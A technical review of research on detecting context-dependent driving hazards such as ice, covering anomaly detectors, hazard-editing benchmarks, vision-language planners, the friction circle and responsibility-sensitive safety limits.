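Ji and colleagues' detector, Xen, covers more kinds of event. It has three parts, called experts. The scene expert scores the whole picture, mainly to catch accidents that involve the car carrying the camera. The interaction expert reconstructs the relative motion of pairs of road users, and the behaviour expert predicts each road user's path separately. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements, then smooths the scores and combines them with equal weights.

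Ji and colleagues trained Xen on 3,275 dashboard videos and tested it on another 1,490, each containing one accident or other anomaly. The videos come from several continents and include rain and snow. They report that Xen detected anomalies better than earlier methods. Their scoring was also more realistic than that of earlier tests, which rescaled the scores within each video. A car on the road can't do that because it would need scores from the rest of the drive.

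Ji and colleagues list slippery roads among the causes of accidents, and they intend Xen's behaviour expert to detect, for example, a single car swerving in snow. But a swerve is unusual on any surface, so the expert can detect it without taking the snow into account. Part of the scene expert uses depth and motion instead of colour, so that an oddly painted car does not raise an alarm. This is sensible, but it also discards the sheen or colour that might reveal ice.

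The choice of training data is a bigger problem for early warnings. Xen learned normal driving from the part of each video before the anomaly starts, which the dataset defines as the moment when an accident becomes inevitable. Suppose a car brakes repeatedly on an icy road for ten seconds and then slides into a lorry. Most of those ten seconds would go into training as normal driving, so the detector would learn to give a low score to a pattern that should have been a warning.

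### Snow, rain and fog

Detectors are much better at recognising a change in the weather. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* treated Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather, as normal. It then used a density method to score images from other sources, based on the internal features of a network that labels what each pixel shows.

| Test images | Area under the curve | False alarms at 95% detection |
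|---|---|---|
| Real fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 0.999 | 0.3% |
| A second collection with only a minor change of setting (A2D2) | 0.999 | 0.6% |
| Roads in India | 0.998 | 0.8% |
| Cityscapes with rain | 0.991 | 4.5% |
| Cityscapes with fog | 0.845 | 64% |

However, the second row shows that the detector separated A2D2 from Cityscapes as easily as it separated snowy and dark scenes, even though A2D2 represented only a minor change of setting. The detector's score measures how much an image differs from the training images, so a harmless change can score as high as a dangerous one.

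The choice of score also mattered a great deal. One score was the network's uncertainty averaged over all the pixels. With this score, one of the two networks tested had an area under the curve of 0.10 on the Indian roads, far worse than guessing, because its uncertainty was on average lower for the unfamiliar images than for the familiar ones.

The poor result for fog seems to come mainly from light fog, which was hard to detect but reduced the accuracy of the networks that label the pixels only a little. The paper compared three densities, which correspond to visibility of roughly 600, 300 and 150 m. The area under the curve was 0.68 for the lightest fog and 0.985 for the densest. On a standard accuracy score, the better network got 75.8% in the lightest fog and 68.5% in the densest. The paper concludes that the detector misses mainly the less critical cases.

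Three fog levels are not many, but the argument is plausible for fog, which is dangerous largely because it hides things. The argument does not apply to hazards that reduce grip, because clear ice can be very dangerous while barely changing the image.

The paper's most carefully controlled comparison added artificial fog to images from Lost and Found, the collection of obstacles on roads, so that the same obstacles appeared in clear air and in fog. The fog hardly affected the better network. Its average precision, which summarises how many of its alarms are correct, was 67% in clear air and 68 to 70% in fog. The other network's average precision fell from 56% to between 50 and 52%, and its false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate rose from 26% to more than 40%.

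However, the labels rightly stayed the same, because a crate on the road is a hazard in any weather. The experiment measures whether fog disrupts obstacle detection. To test context-dependent hazards, the paper would have needed something that fog makes dangerous, such as driving at 130 km/h on an empty motorway. That is acceptable with a clear view but reckless when the driver can see only 50 m.

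### Road surface as an input

Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, did include the road surface in their data. They split 100 hours of test drives on public roads in Europe into six-second windows, each of which became one row of a table. Each row recorded how much the car's speed changed, how well it kept its lane and how close it came to a collision. It also recorded severe rain, glare, a blurred camera image and whether the road was dry, wet or covered in snow.

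The detector was a Deep Isolation Forest. It passes the rows through 50 neural networks with random, untrained weights and builds six isolation trees on the output of each. The networks transform the data in different ways, so a simple cut can isolate combinations of features that would otherwise need many cuts.

The drives had no labels, so Le and colleagues wrote rules to pick out probable anomalies. Some rules pick out contradictions between sensors, such as severe rain on a dry road. Another picks out large changes of speed on wet or snow-covered roads. On a dry road only extreme changes count, so a moderately large change could be normal there but abnormal on snow. Labels from the speed rule are therefore close to what a test of context-dependent hazards needs.

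Of the 100 windows that Le and colleagues' detector scored highest, 84 matched the rules, compared with 65 for an ordinary isolation forest and 12 for 100 random windows. The 84 is the share of the detector's top alarms that matched the rules, although Le and colleagues describe it as the share of probable anomalies that the detector found. If these were the same rules that picked out 550 windows in all, the detector's top 100 contained about 15% of those windows. The 550 windows were only about 2% of the data, so a random 100 should contain about two of them, not 12. Perhaps the rules were looser for this comparison.

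The results also call for caution because the rules use the same features as the detector, which almost guarantees some agreement between them. The results combine all the rules, so the detector might have done well on glare and poorly on snow. Le and colleagues also looked at video frames from the highest-scoring windows and found real hazards, including a car at high speed on a slippery road with unsafe lane boundaries. This is encouraging, but they checked only the most extreme windows.

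Le and colleagues' measure of speed change is also a poor guide to how much grip braking needs. It divides the change by the highest speed in the window, so slowing from 200 to 180 km/h counts as 0.1 and slowing from 30 to 10 km/h counts as 0.67. They chose it because the first kind of slowing is more common. Over six seconds, however, both are a deceleration of 0.93 m/s² and would use nearly all the grip on ice. The measure can therefore differ by a factor of nearly seven when the demand on the tyres is the same.

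### The same behaviour in two contexts

An older benchmark comes closer to the right design, although the context it tests is traffic rather than grip. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, replayed recorded city traffic in a simulator while a person drove one of the cars. Half of the 160 test sequences contained some abnormal driving. A lane change with plenty of room was normal, but a similar move close to oncoming traffic counted as "aggressive shearing". A detector that receives only the car's path could easily confuse the two.

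Wiederer and colleagues compared detectors of abnormal driving with and without information about nearby cars and the map. An autoencoder that received only the car's own path reached an average precision of 59.2%, where guessing would give about 20%. Adding the paths of nearby cars raised this to 59.7%, and adding the map as well lowered it to 57.2%. These figures cover 13 kinds of abnormal driving. Aggressive shearing made up only 9% of the abnormal time steps, so a real improvement in detecting it could have had little effect on the overall figures.

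The scoring method may explain why context helped so little. The autoencoder receives the path it has to reconstruct, so it can do well without using the nearby cars. Wiederer and colleagues suggest that detectors need new training targets to learn from context. The same problem could arise on ice, where an autoencoder's score might not depend on the road surface even if the surface were included in its input.

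*Context-Aware Anomaly Detection Using Vehicle Dynamics* (Chen, Shin and Dadras, 2024) describes CADD, a detector that relies much more on context. CADD checks whether a vehicle responds properly to its own controls. A car may accelerate weakly because of a fault, or because it is going uphill, carrying a heavy load or spinning its wheels. CADD therefore estimates this context (slope, mass and tyre slip) before it decides whether anything is wrong.

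It starts by assuming that slope explains everything. From normal driving it has learned what acceleration to expect for a given pedal position and speed on a level road. If the expected value is â and the measured one is a, the slope that would explain the difference is

θ = arcsin[(â − a)/g]

CADD makes a second estimate from engine torque and gear, a third from vertical acceleration and a fourth from a map, GPS or another sensor. If all four agree, the car is behaving normally. If the first two agree with each other but not with the last two, the load may have changed, and CADD checks whether the implied mass stays constant during the trip. Otherwise it looks for signs of tyre slip, during which acceleration stays the same however hard the driver presses the pedal. If none of these explanations fits, CADD reports an anomaly.

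Suppose a driver brakes with a force that would slow the car at 3 m/s² on a dry, level road, but the car slows at only 1 m/s². The formula gives a slope of −12°, a very steep descent, while the map shows a level road. This mismatch would suggest faulty brakes or false data on dry asphalt, but slip on ice, where CADD would treat the car's behaviour as normal.

Chen and colleagues evaluated CADD on more than 87,000 test cases from real drives and simulations. It detected over 96% of the anomalies and raised false alarms in under 0.5% of normal cases. The anomalies were faults and attacks on the car's data, not road hazards. CADD does label the same weak braking differently in different contexts, but it treats a slippery road as an innocent explanation, whereas a hazard detector would need to flag the road. CADD's slip check could still be useful for warning the driver, though it works only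 once the car's own tyres are slipping.

Two of CADD's developers later addressed danger more directly. In *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen and Shin (2026) point out that a car can respond exactly as commanded and still be unsafe, because safety depends on the context. Their system, CADCA, estimates where nearby vehicles are and then chooses between the driver's commands and the automated system's. In more than 15,700 test cases, it prevented 98% of the wrong decisions that faults or attacks would have caused in rear-end situations. The context it uses is mainly the position and motion of vehicles, and it does not track grip by default.

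These experiments leave the braking example largely untested. A direct test would need repeated braking and steady driving, each on dry roads and on ice, with only the braking on ice labelled as a warning. It would also need to score the braking scenes separately. With equal numbers of all four kinds of scene, a detector that responds to braking and ignores the surface would reach a respectable area under the curve of 0.83 overall, but only 0.5 among the braking scenes, the same as guessing.

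A detector whose input includes the road surface could pass this test by adding a score for ice to a score for braking, so a simple method may be enough. Harder versions could include heavy braking on dry roads, which might get a higher total than gentle braking on ice.

### Language models as detectors

A language model might recognise the danger without any examples of it. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi and colleagues (2023) tried this for odd combinations of familiar objects, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights or a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. They turned the output of an object detector into a written description and asked a language model whether anything in it could mislead the car. The same method would suit ice if the description also included the road surface and the recent behaviour of the car ahead, which are missing from a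 list of objects.

Large language models were also slow for use in a moving car. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a successor by several of the same researchers, therefore split the work into two stages. A fast stage compares a numerical summary of the scene with summaries of earlier, normal scenes. Only if the scene is unusual does a slower language model decide whether it calls for a fallback plan. This saves time, but detection again depends on the scene being unusual. If repeated braking on a wintry road resembles the earlier scenes closely enough, the fast stage won't pass it to the language model, which might have recognized the risk of ice.

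Newer systems such as Alpamayo-1.5 avoid this filter by building the language model into the planner. But tests by Cercola and colleagues showed that correct written reasoning may have little effect on the path these systems plan.

### False alarms when the hazard is rare

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Take the invented fleet from the previous section, with a million windows of driving, of which 500 contain repeated braking on ice. Suppose a detector finds this hazard as well as CADD finds faults, with 96% detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It catches 480 of the 500 windows. It also raises an alarm in 0.5% of the other 999,500, which is about 5,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

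480 / (480 + 4,998) = 8.8%

If each window lasts six seconds, this amounts to three false alarms per hour of driving and one correct alarm about every three and a half hours.

The same detector would look far better on a typical benchmark. In the test by Wiederer and colleagues, about 20% of the labelled time steps were abnormal, and at that rate 98% of the detector's alarms would be correct. Their own detectors were much weaker, and the lowest false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 76%. In the invented fleet, that would mean about 1,600 false alarms for each correct one.

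| Where the detector runs | Windows | Hazards | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with 20% abnormal windows | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 192,000 | 4,000 | 98% |
| All driving | 1,000,000 | 500 | 480 | 4,998 | 9% |
| Only when the air is below 2°C | 100,000 | 500 | 480 | 498 | 49% |

The last row uses the earlier assumption that the air is below 2°C in a tenth of all driving and that all the ice occurs then. Using an ordinary thermometer to switch the detector off in warmer weather removes nine tenths of the false alarms and no correct ones, which helps the driver as much as cutting the detector's false-alarm rate to a tenth of its original value. The real gain would probably be smaller, because snow, spray and dirty cameras are likely to cause extra false alarms in cold weather.

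Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the car does after an alarm. Wiederer and colleagues consider a missed anomaly worse than a false alarm, which is reasonable if the response is mild. Lengthening the gap to the car ahead from two seconds to three has almost no downside, so doing it ten times without need may be worthwhile if the car also does it once on ice. False alarms are more serious if the car brakes hard, because a needless stop on a slippery road can cause a crash.

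## Tests of planners on scenes with rare hazards

A planner has to choose a path that avoids a hazard, not just detect it. Real recordings contain few hazards to test this on. If researchers add one to a recording, the human driver's path may run straight through it, so that path can't serve as the right answer. *ExceptionDrive*, a benchmark from September 2026, instead scores each planned path by how close it comes to the added hazard.

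### Adding hazards to real scenes

The developers started with 850 nuScenes scenes and defined 21 kinds of hazard in six families: sudden emergence (such as a hidden pedestrian stepping into the car's path), blocked lanes, narrow gaps, signals and rules, intersections, and road surfaces. A vision-language model checked all 17,850 combinations of scene and hazard and accepted the 3,446 that made sense. An image editor then added each hazard to the relevant camera views, changing the weather, light, road layout and other traffic as little as possible. After a second check by a vision-language model, 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes remained.

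Each edited scene has a hazard region on the ground. For a physical hazard, this is the area the hazard occupies or makes undrivable. For a red light or a conflict at an intersection, it is the area the car must not enter. The planner produces one path for the original scene and another for the edited one, with the same navigation command and history.

Let uᵢ be 1 if the car's body would enter the hazard region in edited scene i, and 0 otherwise. Let dᵢ be the smallest distance between the car's body and the region, and d_safe the required distance. Over N scenes, the two main measures are:

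unsafe rate = (1/N) Σ uᵢ

clearance score = (1/N) Σ (1 − uᵢ) · min(dᵢ/d_safe, 1)

If the required distance were 1 m, a path through the region would score 0, one that passed 0.4 m away would score 0.4, and any path at least 1 m away would score 1. A third measure, the path shift, is the average distance between matching points on the original and edited paths.

### Results for seven planners

| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance score | Average score when the car stayed out | Path shift |
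|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.11% | 21.03% | 96% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.92% | 19.64% | 93% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.51% | 18.66% | 91% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.26% | 13.89% | 70% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.93% | 10.37% | 57% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.36% | 9.52% | 57% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.13% | 4.86% | 62% | 1.25 m |

Every planner entered the hazard region in more than 78% of the edited scenes, and the best clearance score was 21.03%. ST-P3 and AutoVLA stayed out of the region about equally often, but they differ in the fourth column, which divides the clearance score by the share of scenes in which the car stayed out. When ST-P3 stayed out, it nearly always kept the required distance, while AutoVLA often passed too close.

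Impromptu VLA changed its paths the most and still entered the region in 79% of scenes. This can happen when a planner slows down too little. For example, a planner that would have continued at 5 m/s might slow to 3.5 m/s when the editor adds a hole 8 m ahead. Over three seconds the two paths are 2.25 m apart on average, which is about the shift measured for Impromptu VLA, but the car still reaches the hole after 2.3 seconds. Speeding up by the same amount would give the same path shift. For all seven planners, the shift was larger along the direction of travel than sideways, so they probably changed speed more than they steered.

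Clearance scores varied little with the type of hazard. AutoVLA scored between 9.6% and 12.9% in all six hazard families, and Impromptu VLA scored between 17.9% and 20.3%. A planner that recognised the hazards would probably do better on some kinds than on others, so the results may have depended mostly on the path the planner would have taken without the hazard.

Good results on ordinary driving did not guarantee good results on the rare-hazard scenes. *UniUGP* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares planners on ordinary nuScenes driving and reports the largest average path error, 2.11 m, for ST-P3, a planner from 2022. VAD's error is 1.2 to 1.3 m. ST-P3's first place on the rare-hazard scenes may not mean much, since there were only seven planners and the differences among most of them were small.

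### Could the test be unfair?

The edited images may contain artifacts that cause errors in a planner trained only on real ones. People inspected 168 of the approved edits and accepted 163, so plainly bad edits are too rare to explain an unsafe rate of 78%. But an edit that looks real to a person may still cause a planner to make mistakes. The developers had no separate geometric check that a hazard was in the same place in every camera view, so a planner that combines the views into one map might misplace or miss it. Simulated scenes avoid this particular problem, and Alpamayo-1.5 often drove into obstacles in them too.

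The car's past motion could also mislead the planners. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which extrapolating this motion gave good results on nuScenes without any camera images. In *ExceptionDrive*, the past motion comes from a driver who met no hazard. This is realistic when a pedestrian steps out suddenly, but less so when a collapsed road is visible from far away, because a competent driver would already be slowing down. The planners also never drive the paths they produce. In a closed-loop test, a planner that brakes too little at first could brake harder a moment later, although Alpamayo-1.5 still often crashed in such a test.

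The main results do not include how often the planners' original paths would have entered the same hazard regions, so it is hard to know how often the planners changed their paths to avoid a hazard. If 95% of ST-P3's original paths would have entered the region, its unsafe rate of 78% would mean that it avoided nearly a fifth of the hazards in its way. If the original figure were 80%, it would have avoided almost none. In either case, the planners' edited paths usually ran into the hazard.

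A more basic limitation for context-dependent hazards is that the design changes the hazard and holds the context fixed. The developers note that the same vehicle may require the car to stop if it blocks the lane, or to give way if it is in an intersection. But every edited scene calls for some response, so a planner that braked for anything unusual could do well.

The scores also treat a road-surface hazard as an area to stay out of. That makes sense for a collapsed road but not for ice that covers the whole road. A car that slowed to walking pace and crossed the ice safely would count as unsafe if the hazard region covered the ice.

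The same editing method could test context directly. Researchers could take scenes in which the car ahead is braking or driving steadily, and edit the road to look dry or icy. If v is the planned speed after three seconds, the effect of context on the response to braking would be

(v_steady, ice − v_braking, ice) − (v_steady, dry − v_braking, dry)

A positive score would mean that braking ahead made the planner slow down more on ice than on a dry road. A planner that drove slower on ice by the same amount with or without braking ahead would score zero. *ExceptionDrive*'s comparison covers only one of the two brackets at a time.

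### Written hazard notes

*ExceptionDrive* also tested whether a written reminder helps. An auxiliary vision-language model examined the images and wrote a structured note stating whether there was a hazard, what type it was and which strategy it recommended. The model had definitions of the benchmark's hazards but wasn't told which one a scene contained. A second vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then chose one of five strategies: keeping to the current path, slowing down, stopping, giving way or preparing to pass.

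Without any retraining, the reminder raised the share of acceptable choices from 51.86% to 70.71%. It also cut under-warning, the share of hazardous scenes in which the chosen strategy was not cautious enough, from 45.53% to 29.18%. However, the reminder included a recommendation that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could copy, and it drew on a list of hazards that the model did not receive when it worked alone. The gain could come from the list, the auxiliary model or the way the reminder organised the information. A hazard missing from the list might also be missing from the reminder.

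If both percentages refer to the same scenes, nearly all the errors came from too little caution, and only 2.6% of choices without the reminder and 0.1% with it were wrong in some other way. A model that always chose to stop might therefore have scored very well. To find out whether the reminder improves judgement or only makes the model more cautious, the developers would need to include harmless scenes and count needless stops.

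The reminder changed only the choice of strategy, and no planner received the note. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does give such notes to a planner. A vision-language model describes the hazards in a scene, estimates the risk and recommends a plan. The system converts this text into numbers and feeds them to the planner, which was trained with such notes and also receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a navigation command.

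Tang and colleagues tested HERMES on Waymo's dataset of rare scenes, where human raters score possible paths from 0 to 10. On the validation scenes, HERMES scored 6.81 with the notes and 6.21 without them. The notes reduced the average path error over five seconds from 1.94 to 1.82 m but hardly changed the error at the end of the path (4.82 to 4.81 m). Removing the car's recent motion lowered the score more, to 5.51.

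These results suggest that a hazard note can improve a planned path, but people had checked all the notes for the training and validation scenes. Nobody could check the notes for the hidden test scenes, where HERMES scored 7.39. That was better than the four language-based systems that Tang and colleagues chose for comparison, but Xu and colleagues list a score of 7.54 for a lightweight planner without a language model. There is no test result for HERMES without notes, so the benefit of unchecked notes is unknown.

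The notes can also repeat the cues that planners already rely on too much. One published example recommends going straight partly because the car is "accelerating steadily with minimal lateral deviation". Tang and colleagues show paths for a rainy night and for a dark, wet street, where they mention reduced friction. They describe the paths as cautious but do not show the same streets when dry, so the water may not be the reason for the caution.

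### Waymo's rare scenes

The dataset behind these scores comes from the driverless-taxi company Waymo and contains only real events. Xu and colleagues found them by searching driving logs with rules and a language model. In one check on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search picked out 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. The dataset has 4,021 segments of such driving. The selection criteria include flooded roads, cyclists losing control and pedestrians who are hard to see because of the weather, so some scenes probably contain context-dependent hazards. But the results group the scenes into broad categories, one of which combines flooded roads with animals and debris.

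Raters choose three possible five-second paths for each scene and score them, taking off points for danger, late reactions, illegal manoeuvres, unnecessary braking and inefficiency. A model's path gets the same score as a rated path if it stays close enough to that path, and a lower score if it does not. This is fairer than measuring the distance to the path the recorded vehicle took, because there is often more than one good response. The two measures agreed only loosely across 19 submissions.

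The tolerance may be too generous for slippery roads, however. At 50 km/h, a model's path can be up to 4 m ahead of the rated path after three seconds and 7.2 m ahead after five without losing points. Suppose the best path on an icy road slows from 50 to 41 km/h over five seconds. A model that stays at 50 km/h will be 2.3 m ahead after three seconds and 6.3 m ahead after five, so it gets the same score. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, the faster car would then need 98 m to stop, compared with 66 m for the slower one.

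The score also has a floor of 4, so a terrible path gets the same score as a poor one. Reviewers chose a moment when the recorded vehicle had already begun to respond, so the motion history may contain the start of the correct braking. A model could then score well by continuing to brake, without recognising the hazard. Xu and colleagues used an open-loop test because realistic simulation of the sensors would have required too many resources.

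### Work zones

Work zones provide a closed-loop test and, in one respect, a better test of context, because cones may direct drivers across a double yellow line that they must not normally cross. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) presents ROADWork4D, a set of 4,244 work-zone scenes in 17 US cities reconstructed from dashboard videos. The closed-loop tests use only the 2,201 scenes in which a replay of the human driver's path scored more than 90 out of 100, so these scenes are drivable, at least according to the simulator.

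Ghosh and colleagues gave each planner the exact positions of road users and objects, and scored the planners in two ways. The stricter way allows only the lanes along the human driver's route, while the other allows any lane on the map, as in normal driving. They also repeated the stricter test with all moving traffic removed.

| Planner | Only lanes on the human's route | Any mapped lane | Human's route, no traffic |
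|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 43.0 | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 53.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Pluto with safety rules | 57.5 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

The learned planners did much worse than those with rules. Removing the traffic helped only a little in most cases, so the layout of the work zone seems to be the main difficulty. Pluto with safety rules left the permitted lanes in 17.8% of scenes under strict scoring, but in only 1.2% when any mapped lane was allowed. So in about one scene in six, it drove in a lane that cars can normally use but that the human driver had not used.

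This looks like a failure to adjust to context. Poor vision cannot explain it, because the planners had the positions of the cones. The strict score may exaggerate the failure, though. If two lanes were open and the human driver used one, a planner that used the other would lose points for a safe choice.

More varied training data helped somewhat, as one would expect from the argument from scale. PlanTF improved as Ghosh and colleagues trained it on work zones from more cities, until it matched the Diffusion Planner, which had not trained on any of these scenes. Both still scored less than half as high as the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed. That planner rarely collided, but it cannot change lanes well and often made little progress. The scenes all come from daytime driving in good weather, so they provide no evidence about how the planners handle low grip.

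### Does reasoning in words improve the path?

Some planners write out their reasoning before they produce a path. There is evidence that this slightly improves planned paths in open-loop tests, and better evidence that it improves descriptions of the scene. None of the experiments here ran the same model in a closed loop with and without its reasoning and found that the reasoning improved its driving.

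Lu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of planned paths, using their model UniUGP, which writes its reasoning, plans a path and generates video of what it predicts will happen next. On rare scenes from Waymo's dataset, its path error at three seconds was 1.45 m, compared with 1.58 m for a version without written reasoning and 1.72 m for a version without video generation. Generating video therefore reduced the error about twice as much as written reasoning did. These errors measure distance from the recorded path, so they have the weaknesses already described.

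Waymo's published results do not clearly show a benefit from reasoning either. Of the six methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, the three that reason in words scored 7.99, 7.74 and 7.56, and the other three scored 7.78, 7.72 and 7.54. The highest scorer, Poutine, was also trained with the raters' score as its reward, which Xu and colleagues consider a major reason for its gains. They suggest that reasoning helps a model learn from several datasets at once, but the methods differ in too many ways for a comparison of their scores to test this.

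In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the planned path depends on the text at all. They edited the reasoning of four models and had them plan again with the same images. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the way was clear and the car should continue at its current speed. They measured how far the path moved, then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, since any rewording can move the path slightly. For comparison, they also blanked the camera images.

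| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| Negate the decision with a fixed phrase | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Have a language model change the decision | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. Negating the decision moved its path only 4 cm more than paraphrasing it did. The fourth model, ORION, showed a similar pattern on other scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 was more sensitive to meaning, but even its largest response was only about a fifth of its response to blank cameras, and moved the end of the path by 2.1 m. By comparison, slowing down at 1 m/s² for three seconds moves a car's endpoint by 4.5 m.

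The first row shows that deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed its path no more than rewording it did. So although false text could steer the model, the model's own text added very little. This is an average over many scenes, and the reasoning may matter more in a few difficult ones. Training a model to write explanations could also improve its planning, even if it hardly uses the text afterwards.

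The text does not always describe the path correctly either. In 155 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text described the car going left or right, but the path ended on that side in only 71 of them. The measure is crude, because a car that moves slightly left in its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further right. AutoVLA did much better on one dataset, where its text and path matched in 187 of 202 scenes. But both could be following the navigation command, so the match does not show that the text guides the path.

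Manalu and colleagues also removed objects that had appeared in the models' stated reasons for their actions. The missing object consistently disappeared from the new reasoning, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the text. In this test, the text reflected the changed scene more reliably than the path did.

Experiments with different methods also suggest that written reasoning has little effect on the paths that driving models plan. Chembu and colleagues found that removing the reasoning left the paths of two models nearly unchanged as long as the images and past motion were available. They call the reasoning "functionally decorative". *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a planner trained on a model's own written reasoning to connect the planner more closely to that reasoning. Its performance still dropped drastically without the background information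 it received as text.

Training may strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its path. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design as the older Alpamayo-R1 but received additional training by reinforcement learning, and its path responded much more to two of the three changes of meaning. A stronger connection would help on ice only if the reasoning were correct, since a model that wrongly described the road as dry would also drive as if it were. Alternatively, a vision-language model could set limits on speed and following distance, and a separate controller could enforce them regardless of the path the planner prefers.

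## Simulated driving on dry, wet and snowy roads

A simulator can repeat the same drive in the same traffic and change only the road's grip, a comparison that the tests on edited scenes lacked. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in closed loop with the CARLA simulator. Its system uses a vision-language model to assess the driving conditions, and a separate controller must stay within limits that depend on that assessment.

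### From labels to limits

Every two seconds, the vision-language model receives one image from the front camera and chooses one label each for the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather (clear, heavy rain or dense fog), the time of day and the strength of any artificial lighting. Yang and colleagues ask for labels because vision-language models are more reliable with categories than with exact numbers.

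The system uses a table to convert the surface label into a friction coefficient of 0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet or 0.2 for snow. Each of the other labels has a visibility score between 0 and 1, and the system averages these scores, leaving out the lighting score in daytime.

The friction coefficient and the visibility score then determine the safety envelope, which is the set of accelerations and steering angles that the controller may use in the current state. Every action in the envelope must require no more grip than the road provides, keep a minimum gap to the car ahead, and leave the car able to stop any sideways drift before it reaches the edge of its lane.

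Twenty times a second, the controller predicts the car's motion a short way ahead and searches for the best plan inside the envelope. It carries out the first step of that plan and then starts again. The vision-language model takes about 1.2 seconds per image, so the controller keeps using the latest labels in the meantime.

### The friction circle

Tyres have a single supply of grip for braking and steering. If aₓ is the car's acceleration along its direction of travel and a_y its sideways acceleration, the limit is

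√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg

On a graph of lengthwise and sideways acceleration, the car has to stay inside a circle of radius μg. In a bend of radius R, the sideways acceleration at speed v is v²/R, so a car that takes a 100 m bend at 50 km/h needs 1.93 m/s² to follow the road. The limit is 7.85 m/s² on dry asphalt, which leaves 7.6 m/s² for braking, but only 1.96 m/s² on snow, which leaves 0.36 m/s². If the car slows to 40 km/h before the snowy bend, it has about 1.5 m/s² left for braking, about four times as much.

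VLM-CASE therefore penalises plans that would use too much of the available grip in an upcoming bend. When the label changes from dry to snow, the penalty starts at a lower speed, and the car slows down before the bend.

### The minimum gap

The limit on following distance comes from responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wanted to turn the legal duty of reasonable care into conditions a computer can check. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the aim as a set of rules with a mathematical proof that obeying them avoids collisions.

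For one car behind another, the rule assumes that the car in front may suddenly brake at a rate of up to b_f. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, and may even accelerate at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate b_r. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the distance that the front car covers before it stops. The proof has to check only two moments, because the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

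VLM-CASE sets the braking deceleration b_r to μg, the maximum that road friction allows, unless the brakes can't achieve it. It also adds a margin that grows as speed increases or visibility worsens.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the response takes one second without any acceleration, visibility is perfect and the front car brakes at 7.85 m/s². The minimum gap is then

μ = 0.8: 13.9 + 12.3 − 12.3 = 13.9 m

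μ = 0.2: 13.9 + 49.2 − 12.3 = 50.8 m

In the second calculation, the front car brakes as hard as on dry asphalt while the rear car is on snow, which could happen if the front car has just reached a cleared stretch of road. If the snow limited both cars equally, the last two terms would cancel and 14 m would be enough. The extra 37 m is therefore needed only because the two cars differ in grip.

The theorem depends on the front car braking no harder than b_f and the rear car being able to brake at b_r. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that these values could differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and they wanted regulators to help set them. They also warned against extreme values. With no limit on b_f, for example, a car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally.

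VLM-CASE uses an image to select the value of b_r, so the guarantee holds only if the real grip is at least as high as the label implies.

### Braking behind another car

In the main test, the car followed another that drove at a constant speed and then braked hard to a stop. Yang and colleagues used two maps, with three speeds on each (from 40 to 90 km/h), and repeated every combination three times, giving each controller 18 runs per condition. A run failed if the car left its lane or stopped too close to the car in front, so not every failure was a crash.

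| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, heavy rain at night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety envelope | 100% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Vision-language controller without a grip model | 100% | 77.8% | 50% |
| Fixed envelope (always μ = 0.8 and perfect visibility) | 100% | 94.4% | 50% |
| Envelope that adapts only to visibility | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Envelope that adapts only to friction | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
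| Full VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

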